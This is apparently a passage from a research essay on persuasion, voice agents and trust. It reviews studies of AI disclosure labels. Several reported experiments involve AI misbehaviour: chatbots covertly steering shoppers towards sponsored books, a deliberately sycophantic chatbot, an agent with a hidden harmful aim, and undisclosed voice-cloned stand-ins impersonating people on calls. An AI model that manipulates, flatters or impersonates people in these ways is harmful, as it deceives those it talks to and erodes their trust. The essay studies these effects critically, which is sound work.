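There were 92 participants, exactly 23 in each group. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

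n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the difference, expressed in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. For n = 23, the formula gives a d of about 0.83, so groups of this size can reliably detect only very large differences.

| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed in each group | Chance of detecting it with 23 in each group |
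|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | About 6% |
| 0.2 | 393 | About 10% |
| 0.5 | 63 | About 40% |
| 0.8 | 25 | About 75% |

If voice or video raised trust by 0.1 standard deviations, a study like this one would miss the effect about 94 times in 100. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect subtle effects.

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is too small to worry about in one phone call, but it adds up over many. Suppose half of all landlords would agree to a written request to pay rent late, and a voice made them more willing by that amount. About 54% would then agree. Over a million calls, 40,000 more landlords would accept late rent.

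The study had other problems besides its size. The text group also saw the aged portrait, so it was not really text alone. The talking face's lips and voice drifted out of sync, which may have cancelled any advantage it had. The study measured persuasion by asking participants how persuasive they found the system, and they had come to hear from their future selves, not to resist a request. The study is therefore weak evidence about the landlord in either direction.

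One of its minor findings may matter more than the main one. In the text group, just over half of the messages were about careers and business. In the voice and talking-face groups, more of them were about the meaning of life and hopes for the future. If people tell a voice agent things they would not type, the agent has more information it could use to influence them, even if the voice itself does not persuade anyone. With 23 people per group, a few talkative ones could have produced this pattern, so it is mainly a reason to run a larger study.

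### Other evidence on voice and video

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued aloud with GPT-5. These conversations shifted their opinions more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. So spoken AI can persuade, but this comparison can't show whether it persuades better than text. The participants could also read a transcript as they talked.

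The evidence on video concerns messages and conversations between people. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, recent large studies found that political messages were slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

I guess from this evidence that a pleasant voice or a face adds a little to the influence of the same words, probably nearer 0.1 standard deviations than 0.8. Personalisation had little effect in the political experiments, which is also some reason to doubt that tailoring the tone to the listener would add much. But it is a weak reason, because those models tailored their arguments to what people had written about themselves and could not hear a person waver.

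Moore and colleagues' system couldn't either, because it turned participants' speech into text before GPT-5 received it. Albrecht and colleagues also had a language model write the words for a separate program to speak. Neither study tested a speech-to-speech model like Dessa. No experiment here has measured the change of pitch that the philosophers would argue about.

A familiar voice can have a separate influence by misleading the listener about who is speaking. If the landlord would give two more weeks to Ana but not to a program, the clone of her voice determined the outcome. That influence doesn't depend on warmth or tone, and a 0.1 effect in a laboratory would not measure it.

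### The sponsored books

If an agent's influence is hard to avoid, telling people about it seems an obvious remedy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 American readers of e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using an ordinary search page or by chatting with one of five leading language models. A random fifth of the books on offer were "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering, and towards which books. The last column below shows their answers scored from 0 to 100, with 0 for anyone who noticed no steering.

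| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9 |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9 |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1 |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5 |

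If participants had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The persuasive chatbot raised the share who picked one by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page. Adding a warning and label lowered it by 5.7 points, about 15% of that increase, but the drop was not statistically significant. Allowing for sampling error, the warning and label could have removed anywhere from none of the increase to about a third of it. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labelled version some weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

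Removing the instruction to persuade worked far better. The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first drew 26.8% of people to them, which closes 89% of the same gap. Whoever writes an agent's instructions can therefore limit its influence much more than a label can.

The chatbots' methods suggest why the label did so little. They praised the sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of success were doubts about the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. A "Sponsored" label marks the book that someone paid to promote, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has just described a better one without enthusiasm. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

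A more innocent explanation is that people saw the label, liked the sound of the book and took it anyway, which would not clearly mean they had been fooled. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the rest, and participants weren't spending their own money. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people in the persuasive conditions kept the book about as often as everyone else.

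After the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasive condition, including the one with labels. If people had already learned what they wanted to know from the labels, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in that condition.

### General warnings and specific ones

When people ask a chatbot about a quarrel rather than about what to buy, it can influence them by agreeing with them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Above the chat, participants saw either no banner, a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", a warning that the chatbot might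 agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning with an added statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. With the stronger warnings, people trusted the chatbot slightly less and were less keen to use it again. But they still believed they had been right in the quarrel, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

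The title slightly overstates the results. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an effect as absent only if they could rule out anything as large as 0.15 standard deviations. The stronger warnings might have helped by as much as 0.19 or 0.20 on the question of whether people thought they were in the right, so the results rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

Smith and colleagues got a very different result with DISARM, an interface that tags manipulative messages during a conversation. Each tag names the kind of pressure the message applies (emotional, cognitive or social). Opening the tag highlights the relevant words and shows the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Those who had DISARM shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less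 than those who did not.

Part of the answer is probably that specific warnings work and general ones don't. A general warning such as "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" leaves readers to decide whether that is happening now, and most people in a quarrel think they are right. A tag on the sentence that has just flattered them is harder to dismiss as meant for other people.

But the studies differ in more than how specific the warnings were. DISARM also told people the agent's aim, which was bad for them. People who learn that an adviser is steering them towards harm have a good reason to reject its advice, whatever its tactics. A shopper who learns that a publisher paid for a recommendation has a much weaker reason, because the book may still be good. People may also enjoy hearing that they were right, and a warning doesn't take that pleasure away. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest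 that flattery works by making people feel understood, and none of their warnings reduced that feeling.

Some of the 78% may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. It is slightly embarrassing to report that you believed an agent after an interface has repeatedly flagged its messages as manipulative. Because the agent was manipulating everyone, the comparison also doesn't test whether DISARM would make people distrust an honest adviser.

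The bookshop experiment could be adapted to separate these explanations. A note under each reply could say that the chatbot had just listed two drawbacks of the unsponsored book and none of the sponsored one. This would expose a specific tactic without revealing a harmful aim. If people then chose sponsored books much less often, exposing the tactic would be enough. If they didn't, DISARM probably owes much of its success to exposing the motive.

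### Warnings on the phone

DISARM's method is hard to use on a call. The landlord can't scroll back to a sentence and open an explanation of it, and a voice that interrupted to name each tactic would make conversation impossible. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of DISARM on 12 people, who found a detailed panel overwhelming even in a text chat. The landlord's own phone could perhaps show a short alert while he talked, but it would have to analyse the call.

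Writing such a warning would also require knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues knew because they had given their agent its hidden objective. Outside a laboratory, only the provider is sure to know whether an agent has an aim beyond its user's request, and a provider with something to hide won't disclose it.

The remaining option is the short spoken notice that European law already requires. It would change how a man who believes he is talking to his tenant understands the whole call. A similar banner had no effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, but the participants had sat down to chat with a chatbot and presumably knew what it was, so the banner told them nothing new.

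It is less certain whether the notice would also make the landlord harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their work on expert persuaders, note that labels on AI-generated messages have not been found to make the messages less persuasive. A landlord who hears the notice might judge the request on its merits and agree, and he would still have been told what he was entitled to know. But a provider shouldn't offer the notice as protection against an agent built to win his agreement. If the worry is that the agent adjusts its voice until he gives in, the provider has to prevent it from making those adjustments.

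### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure what voice adds by copying the landlord's situation more closely. They could recruit people who are each owed £20 for an earlier task and who agree, some weeks ahead, that a person or a program may contact them at an unannounced time. An agent would then contact them and ask them to wait for the money so that someone else can be paid first, and they would say how many days they will wait. Participants would have consented to the study without choosing this conversation, and they would be deciding about real money.

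Chance would decide how the request reached them:

- as text that appears at speaking speed
- in a synthetic voice with a steady tone
- in a voice from a current speech model that reacts to hesitation
- in the same reactive voice, with a face on a video call

The content has to be identical across versions, which is difficult when agents make up their sentences as they go. Researchers could write the request, the reasons and the answers to likely questions beforehand, and let the agent choose only which answer to give and how to say it. Showing the text at speaking speed would keep the written version from winning by presenting more words, as it did against the debaters.

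To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two versions, they would need about 1,570 people for each, or 6,280 in all, plus more to make up for those who hang up. A yes-or-no outcome would require more people than a count of days because it carries less information. Where the law allows it, half of the people in every group could hear at the start that the caller is an AI, which would also test the notice without adding anyone to the study.

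Testing a familiar voice would require a separate trial. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends and, with one friend's consent, clone that friend's voice and use it to ask the other for the delay.

A finding of no difference would be informative this time because the groups are larger. With 23 people per group, even identical averages are consistent with a true difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations in either direction, but with 1,570 per group that limit would fall to about 0.07.

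## What happens to trust between people when an AI may be speaking?

Suppose the landlord gives Ana her two weeks, the rent arrives on the new date, and a month later she mentions in passing that her agent made the call. He has lost no money, but he may well feel she let him down. The next time he hears her voice on the phone, he will wonder whether it is hers.

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could tell the time by it. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were only relying on his habits. People who trust someone also depend on that person's goodwill, so that person can betray them.

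The call affected the landlord's trust in the agent, in Ana and in telephone voices differently. He had no opinion of the agent before he learned about it, and he may now find it reliable enough. He trusted Ana, and she betrayed that trust. He may also stop trusting familiar voices on the phone, as Dennett's argument about forged banknotes implies, which would make things harder for his other tenants, although they did nothing wrong.

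Nearly all the experiments concern trust in the person behind a message, and most measure it with questionnaires. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) uses the common definition of trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another person's actions. Ratings can capture some of that willingness, but they can't show whether people who give low scores feel betrayed or have only lowered their expectations.

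### Suspicion and suggested replies

In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people the profiles of Airbnb hosts and asked how much they trusted each host. Participants who believed that AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who believed that people had written them all. Participants who believed that the set was mixed distrusted the hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the androids in *Blade Runner* that pass for human. Email inboxes now contain a similar mix of human and AI writing.

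A year later Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung reported the opposite effect. They had pairs of people chat in an app that suggested ready-made replies, and participants trusted their partners more when the app made suggestions. If a conversation went badly, they gave the AI some of the blame that their partner would otherwise have received. Hohenstein and Jung borrowed Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this, although here the blame shifted from a person to the machine.

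The two findings are compatible. In a further study in 2023, Hohenstein and colleagues found that people who used suggested replies seemed friendlier and more cooperative to their partners, while people suspected of using them seemed less so. People therefore benefited most from the AI's wording when their partners didn't suspect they had used it.

### What an AI label changes about the sender

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* reports two experiments in which people treated AI-labelled messages as weaker evidence of character. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John and then read a message from him. For some participants, the message ended with a note that "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

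In the first experiment, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The score was the first rating divided by the sum of the two, so ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one gave 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. A score of 0.5 meant that the message was no evidence either way about John's warmth. On average, an apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. A message blaming the participant scored 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, though this second difference could be due to chance.

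The second experiment asked 280 people to rate John's warmth directly, from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's score by about a point when he apologised but did not lower it when he blamed someone. A general dislike of AI in messages should have lowered his score both times. There is weaker evidence that the label protects people who send unkind messages, because the small rises for boasting and blaming were not statistically significant, with only about 35 people in each group.

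Few participants concluded that John didn't care. The researchers asked those who saw the label why he had used AI. Of the 145 reasons they gave, 73 were that John needed help finding the words, and 9 were that he had little regard for the other person. But participants who saw the label did think he was less competent. The quality of the writing can't explain this difference, because ChatGPT wrote all of John's messages, including those without a label.

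Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, measured how readers' opinions of an author change when they are told about AI use after reading the text. In the study, 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from an encyclopedia entry to a letter for a friend in hospital, and rated each author. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text an AI had written or edited, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. An AI had actually written all of the texts, and the researchers made up the percentages, which ranged from 0 to 100.

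Across 990 such evaluations, readers trusted writers less the larger the share of the text attributed to AI, and also found them less caring, competent and likeable. The effect was strongest for personal letters, whose writers lost about three more points for caring than writers of descriptive texts, on a scale from −18 to 18. They lost less for competence, though, so readers apparently considered it sensible to get help with such a letter but thought less of the writer as a friend. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter described as only 10% AI.

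This design probably exaggerates how much honesty hurts readers' opinion of a writer. The writers in Nakano and colleagues' study never disclosed anything themselves. Readers formed an opinion of them and then learned from someone else how the texts were produced, which is closer to the writers being caught than to their being honest. Participants also rated the same writer twice, with only the disclosure in between, so they could guess fairly easily what the researchers were interested in.

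An older study, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), found no evidence that AI labels made people see text messages more negatively, though its participants were mainly science and engineering students. Nakano and colleagues found that readers who knew more about AI were more forgiving. Both results suggest that this penalty depends on the reader, so a landlord might or might not impose it.

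### Thirteen experiments on admitting it

The largest body of evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments involving more than 5,000 people in total. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's own account, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

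Trust still fell when the person used gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Even people who often used AI themselves trusted the discloser less, which is hard to square with Nakano and colleagues' study, where readers were more forgiving. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use than when the person admitted it.

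Glessmer (2025), who writes about university teaching, highlights two comparisons in this work. Students had less trust in a teacher who disclosed using AI to grade than in one who had left the grading to a teaching assistant, so delegation alone does not explain the difference. People also had less trust in a person who admitted using AI than in an AI agent that did the same task by itself. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to confusion over who did what. If they are right, an agent that says "I'm an AI calling for Ana" might do her less harm than Ana admitting that an AI wrote her letter, because the landlord knows who is talking. None of these experiments involved phone calls, so this is a guess.

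In their 2026 paper, Schilke and Reimann studied why people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI, first through written interviews and then by asking people to judge imaginary cases. They found that disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, then made the person seem less committed to the work, and finally less authentic. For instance, a manager who says she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants has departed from how people expect hiring to be done, and she seems to have skipped the effort and not used her own judgement.

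### Why senders have a reason to hide it

Telling recipients that an AI is involved respects them but hurts their impression of the sender. To test how saying nothing about AI affects that impression, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and judge its sender. Some participants learned that the sender had written it, some that an AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest heard nothing about AI.

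In Zhu and Molnar's study, participants who knew that an AI had written an email thought much worse of the sender. Those who were told nothing about AI judged the sender almost exactly as if they knew a person had written it. Yet 46% of the participants said they had used AI to write messages in the past two weeks. The researchers call the impressions people form when they don't know AI was used "overly positive".

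They base this on a simple model in which a reader who isn't sure should average the two impressions:

I = p × I(AI) + (1 − p) × I(human)

Suppose a reader would give a sender 80 out of 100 for writing an email and 40 for having an AI write it. If AI wrote 46% of emails, a reader who couldn't tell who wrote one should give its sender about 62. But the 46% is the share of people who had used AI at least once in two weeks, and they may still have written most of their messages themselves. If AI wrote 5% of all emails, the right score would be 78, and a reader who gave 80 would be only slightly too generous. Readers were probably too generous, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

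For the sender, though, the result is simple: silence cost nothing. Whether it stays free depends on the risk of exposure. Call the trust a sender loses by disclosing d, the larger amount she loses if someone exposes her e, and the chance of exposure q. If she cares only about her reputation, hiding is the better bet whenever

q × e < d

If exposure damages trust twice as much as disclosure does, hiding AI use preserves more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. If only one hidden use in twenty comes to light, exposure would have to do twenty times as much damage as disclosure to deter someone from hiding it. Many people disclose anyway because they think they should, and they lose trust as a result. Schilke and Reimann list this among their worries, since a rule that hurts only those who follow it encourages others to keep quiet.

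Schilke and Reimann propose making AI use normal by having workplaces treat it as legitimate. Familiarity should weaken the complaint that using AI is unusual, but I doubt it would do as much for the complaint that it is inauthentic, for the reasons Battisti gives. Zhu and Molnar's study adds to my doubt, because nearly half of the participants used AI for their own messages and they still marked other people down for it.

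Labels could also be more precise. "Made with AI" covers both a corrected comma and a letter that the sender never read, and readers care about the difference. Nakano and colleagues' readers described the use of AI as appropriate help in 183 comments, 68% of which concerned texts with a stated AI share below half. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which AI help made an apology seem less sincere, but the effect was smaller when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with a background in machine learning judged summaries of research papers. They preferred summaries that a person had written and an AI had edited to those written by either alone. However, they were judging the text, and people may like a text and still think less of its author.

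However, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the AI had only proofread the text. A precise label would therefore probably reduce the loss of trust but not prevent it. The label also has to be true, and a sender who would lose trust by admitting that an AI wrote her letter has an obvious reason to say that it only checked the spelling.

The remaining option is to punish concealment, which raises e, but it is hard to identify the right people to punish. Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study could not reliably tell which summaries an AI had written, though they were confident that they could. The paper opens with a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled after faculty decided that his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's. He said he had used AI only to check his grammar. Whether or not that was true, heavy penalties based on a reader's judgment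 of style will sometimes fall on people who wrote every word themselves.

Disclosure is easier to handle for phone agents than for letters. The provider knows when its agent is speaking, so it can make the agent say it is an AI on every call, and a regulator can test this by receiving a few calls. Ana then doesn't have to decide whether to disclose, and she is at no disadvantage compared with other users of the same service. She may still be at a disadvantage compared with tenants who make their own calls.

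### Stand-ins at work

An agent that takes someone's place at work puts that person's existing relationships with colleagues at risk. Researchers call an agent that replaces an absent person in a meeting or conversation a surrogate or a stand-in.

*Conversational Agents on Your Behalf* (Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara, 2025) tested an unannounced AI agent in voice calls. Each of 18 pairs had three conversations about imaginary students while one person secretly did sums. In one conversation, an agent did all the talking for that person, using clips of their recorded speech. In another, the person and the agent shared the talking, and in the third there was no agent.

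Only 3 of the 18 partners suspected anything, and two of them already knew about the team's research. Partners rated the three conversations about equally good, but the people whose voices the agent used rated the conversations they had handed over as worse than their own, and some worried about what the agent was saying. Being able to listen and step in gave them peace of mind, but they followed the conversation so closely that they solved no more sums than they did without an agent.

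The partners' explanations of the agent's mistakes matter more for trust. When it repeated a question, some assumed that they had been unclear. One partner kept referring to a student as "they", and the agent kept replying with "he", which from a colleague would look like stubbornness or contempt. After the researchers revealed the agent, one partner made the opposite mistake and blamed the software for a repeated question that had come from a person who hadn't heard the answer. Once people know that an agent might be speaking, they can blame it for a colleague's real inattention, and they value her real attention somewhat less.

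Fifteen participants thought using such an agent might seem disrespectful, and most could imagine using one only for routine conversations. They talked about fictional students for five minutes, with nothing at stake.

People have responded more warmly to stand-ins that are announced. Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues (2025), in *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent*, tested them in virtual-reality meetings with 45 people. The stand-in had a body, nodded as it listened, and gave answers prepared for the agenda, while a researcher secretly controlled it. Attendees treated its answers as real input from the absent person and used them to reach decisions. The design lets the absent person later watch the recording from the stand-in's viewpoint and add or correct things, an option a tenant lacks once their agent has hung up.

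Bai and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Leong and colleagues with 39 people in ten teams. Some teams met a "Ditto" that looked and sounded like their absent colleague, and others met a plain delegate that didn't. Teams with the Ditto felt more as if their colleague was present, and they trusted it more. I find this only partly encouraging, because a familiar face doesn't make an answer more accurate, and people may trust the stand-in more than they should.

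In a less controlled test, described in *IRL Dittos*, Lee, Junuzovic and colleagues (2025) projected a life-sized image of a remote intern in a Microsoft Research hallway for two hours a day over four days. It spoke in a clone of the intern's voice and greeted people who came near. Twenty-one people talked to it. The intern's friends mostly enjoyed this, and one used the projection to arrange to meet for coffee. People who had never met the intern were often unsure who they were talking to.

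The projection also mentioned an office birthday party that did not exist, and it surprised one man by bringing up his interest in ships, which the intern had heard about secondhand. It interrupted people when they paused. A colleague who knew the intern only from meetings asked whether the software was at fault ("Can I blame the IRL Ditto for being rude") or the intern was like that. Two strangers had no doubt that the software was to blame. Four days with one intern can't show which reaction is more common, but the colleague's question was reasonable because the researchers had made the projection a little more outgoing than usual.

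### Twin agents

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, treat that colleague's question as a general problem. They discuss "twin agents", which represent what a particular person knows and how she thinks when she isn't available. Engineers want a digital twin of a turbine to match the turbine as closely as possible, but Andersson and Elmqvist want a twin agent to resemble the person without ever passing for her or committing her to anything. They count impersonation as a design failure.

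Even an honest twin is hard to judge. Suppose Ana's twin tells a colleague that she opposes a new project, and he finds this odd. There are at least these explanations:

- The agent has an incomplete picture of Ana.
- The colleague doesn't know Ana's views as well as he thought.
- The language model made something up, flattered him or drifted off the subject.

Suppose Ana is away until Monday and her AI twin answers a colleague's question for her. He can't tell from the answer alone whether it reflects what she thinks. With ordinary software, people gradually learn where it fails by comparing its answers with the facts. He can check the twin's answer by asking Ana when she returns, so Andersson and Elmqvist go too far when they argue that a twin's colleagues can't make this comparison because they have no independent access to what she thinks. But by then he may have acted on the answer,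 and he may not want to ask, since the question implies that he doubts either her agent or her.

Their remedies seem right to me. A twin should separate what Ana said from what it has inferred, and point to the source, such as a line in her project brief. It should say when it is going beyond what it knows of her, and make it easy to raise doubts with her. The design project that proposed these remedies was still under way, and nobody had yet tested whether colleagues would find them useful.

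The same rule would have changed the landlord call. "Ana asked me to request two more weeks" reports something Ana said, while "She's been ill, and it's been hard on her" may be the agent's own conclusion from three emails. Both sentences sound equally like Ana when the agent speaks in her voice.

### Willing to send, unwilling to receive

People who let an agent speak for them may also find themselves talking to other people's agents. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, most of whom answered in Russian. The survey showed users mock-ups of an agent that chats with their matches, then asked how they would feel about their own agent talking to a potential partner while they were away, and about someone else's agent replying to them.

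About 41% of respondents were more willing to send an AI agent than to deal with one, and only 2% had the opposite preference. Leshchikova and colleagues estimated the average probability of each kind of willingness twice, first counting only the most positive answers, then adding "might" answers at half weight.

| | Definite answers only | Half credit for "might" |
|---|---|---|
| Would send an agent | 0.38 | 0.50 |
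| Would engage with someone else's agent | 0.116 | 0.256 |
| Both, for a one-way contact | 0.044 | 0.128 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. This assumes that the sender's attitude is independent of the receiver's, as if the platform paired people at random. On that assumption, both sides would accept the arrangement in 4% to 13% of one-way contacts.

Two people can use agents with each other only if each is willing both to send and to receive. Of the respondents, 11% gave the most positive answer to both questions, so in about 1.2% of random pairs (0.11 × 0.11) both people would give those answers. Squaring 0.044 would give too low a figure, because the same person's two answers are closely related.

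People are not paired at random, and women were less willing than men on both counts. A man's agent that contacted a woman would therefore be definitely welcome 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.4% for a woman's agent contacting a man. A platform could raise the overall chance of a definite welcome from 11.6% to 39.4% by sending agents only to the most receptive quarter of users. It could also let people send agents only if they would probably deal with one themselves, which sounds fair but would exclude about 65% of likely senders.

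People have a reason to be more willing to send an agent than to receive one. The sender saves effort and keeps control of the agent, while the recipient gives attention to a person who isn't there. Leshchikova and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may also account for some of the gap, because only one of the questions mentioned being away. The answers were also about mock-ups, and they came from people looking for a partner, who would surely be more particular than a restaurant receiving a booking because conversation is their main purpose.

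The figures also apply only if the receiver knows that an AI is speaking. An agent that didn't disclose this would get more replies, including many from people who would have refused had they known. A platform that measured success by replies would count those replies as matches.

### The next time Ana phones

The landlord now knows that hearing Ana's voice doesn't prove he is talking to her. He could hang up and call her number, but that won't help if her agent also answers her phone. They could agree on a code word that she never types or says near her devices. He could ask about something that isn't in her email, or insist on seeing her in person. Each of these checks works tolerably well, but puts a small strain on a relationship that didn't need them before.

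Researchers mostly don't know whether people get over this. Cheng and colleagues call for longer studies, because none of their participants had used an agent to speak for them before, and some of the discomfort may have come from novelty. Their sessions lasted about two hours, and the hallway study lasted four days. In most of the experiments on disclosure, people judged a sender they had never met, who was often fictional.

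None of this research followed friends, colleagues or families who use agents with each other for months. A sister who learns that an agent wrote her brother's birthday message to her may not mind, because she has decades of other evidence about him, or she may mind far more than a stranger would. Families might settle on rules, with agents arranging the visits and people making the calls, or the agents might arrange things so smoothly that the calls stop. Researchers can't tell which of these outcomes is likely from a questionnaire filled in after one message, and a 16% fall in students' trust in a professor is weak evidence for any of them.
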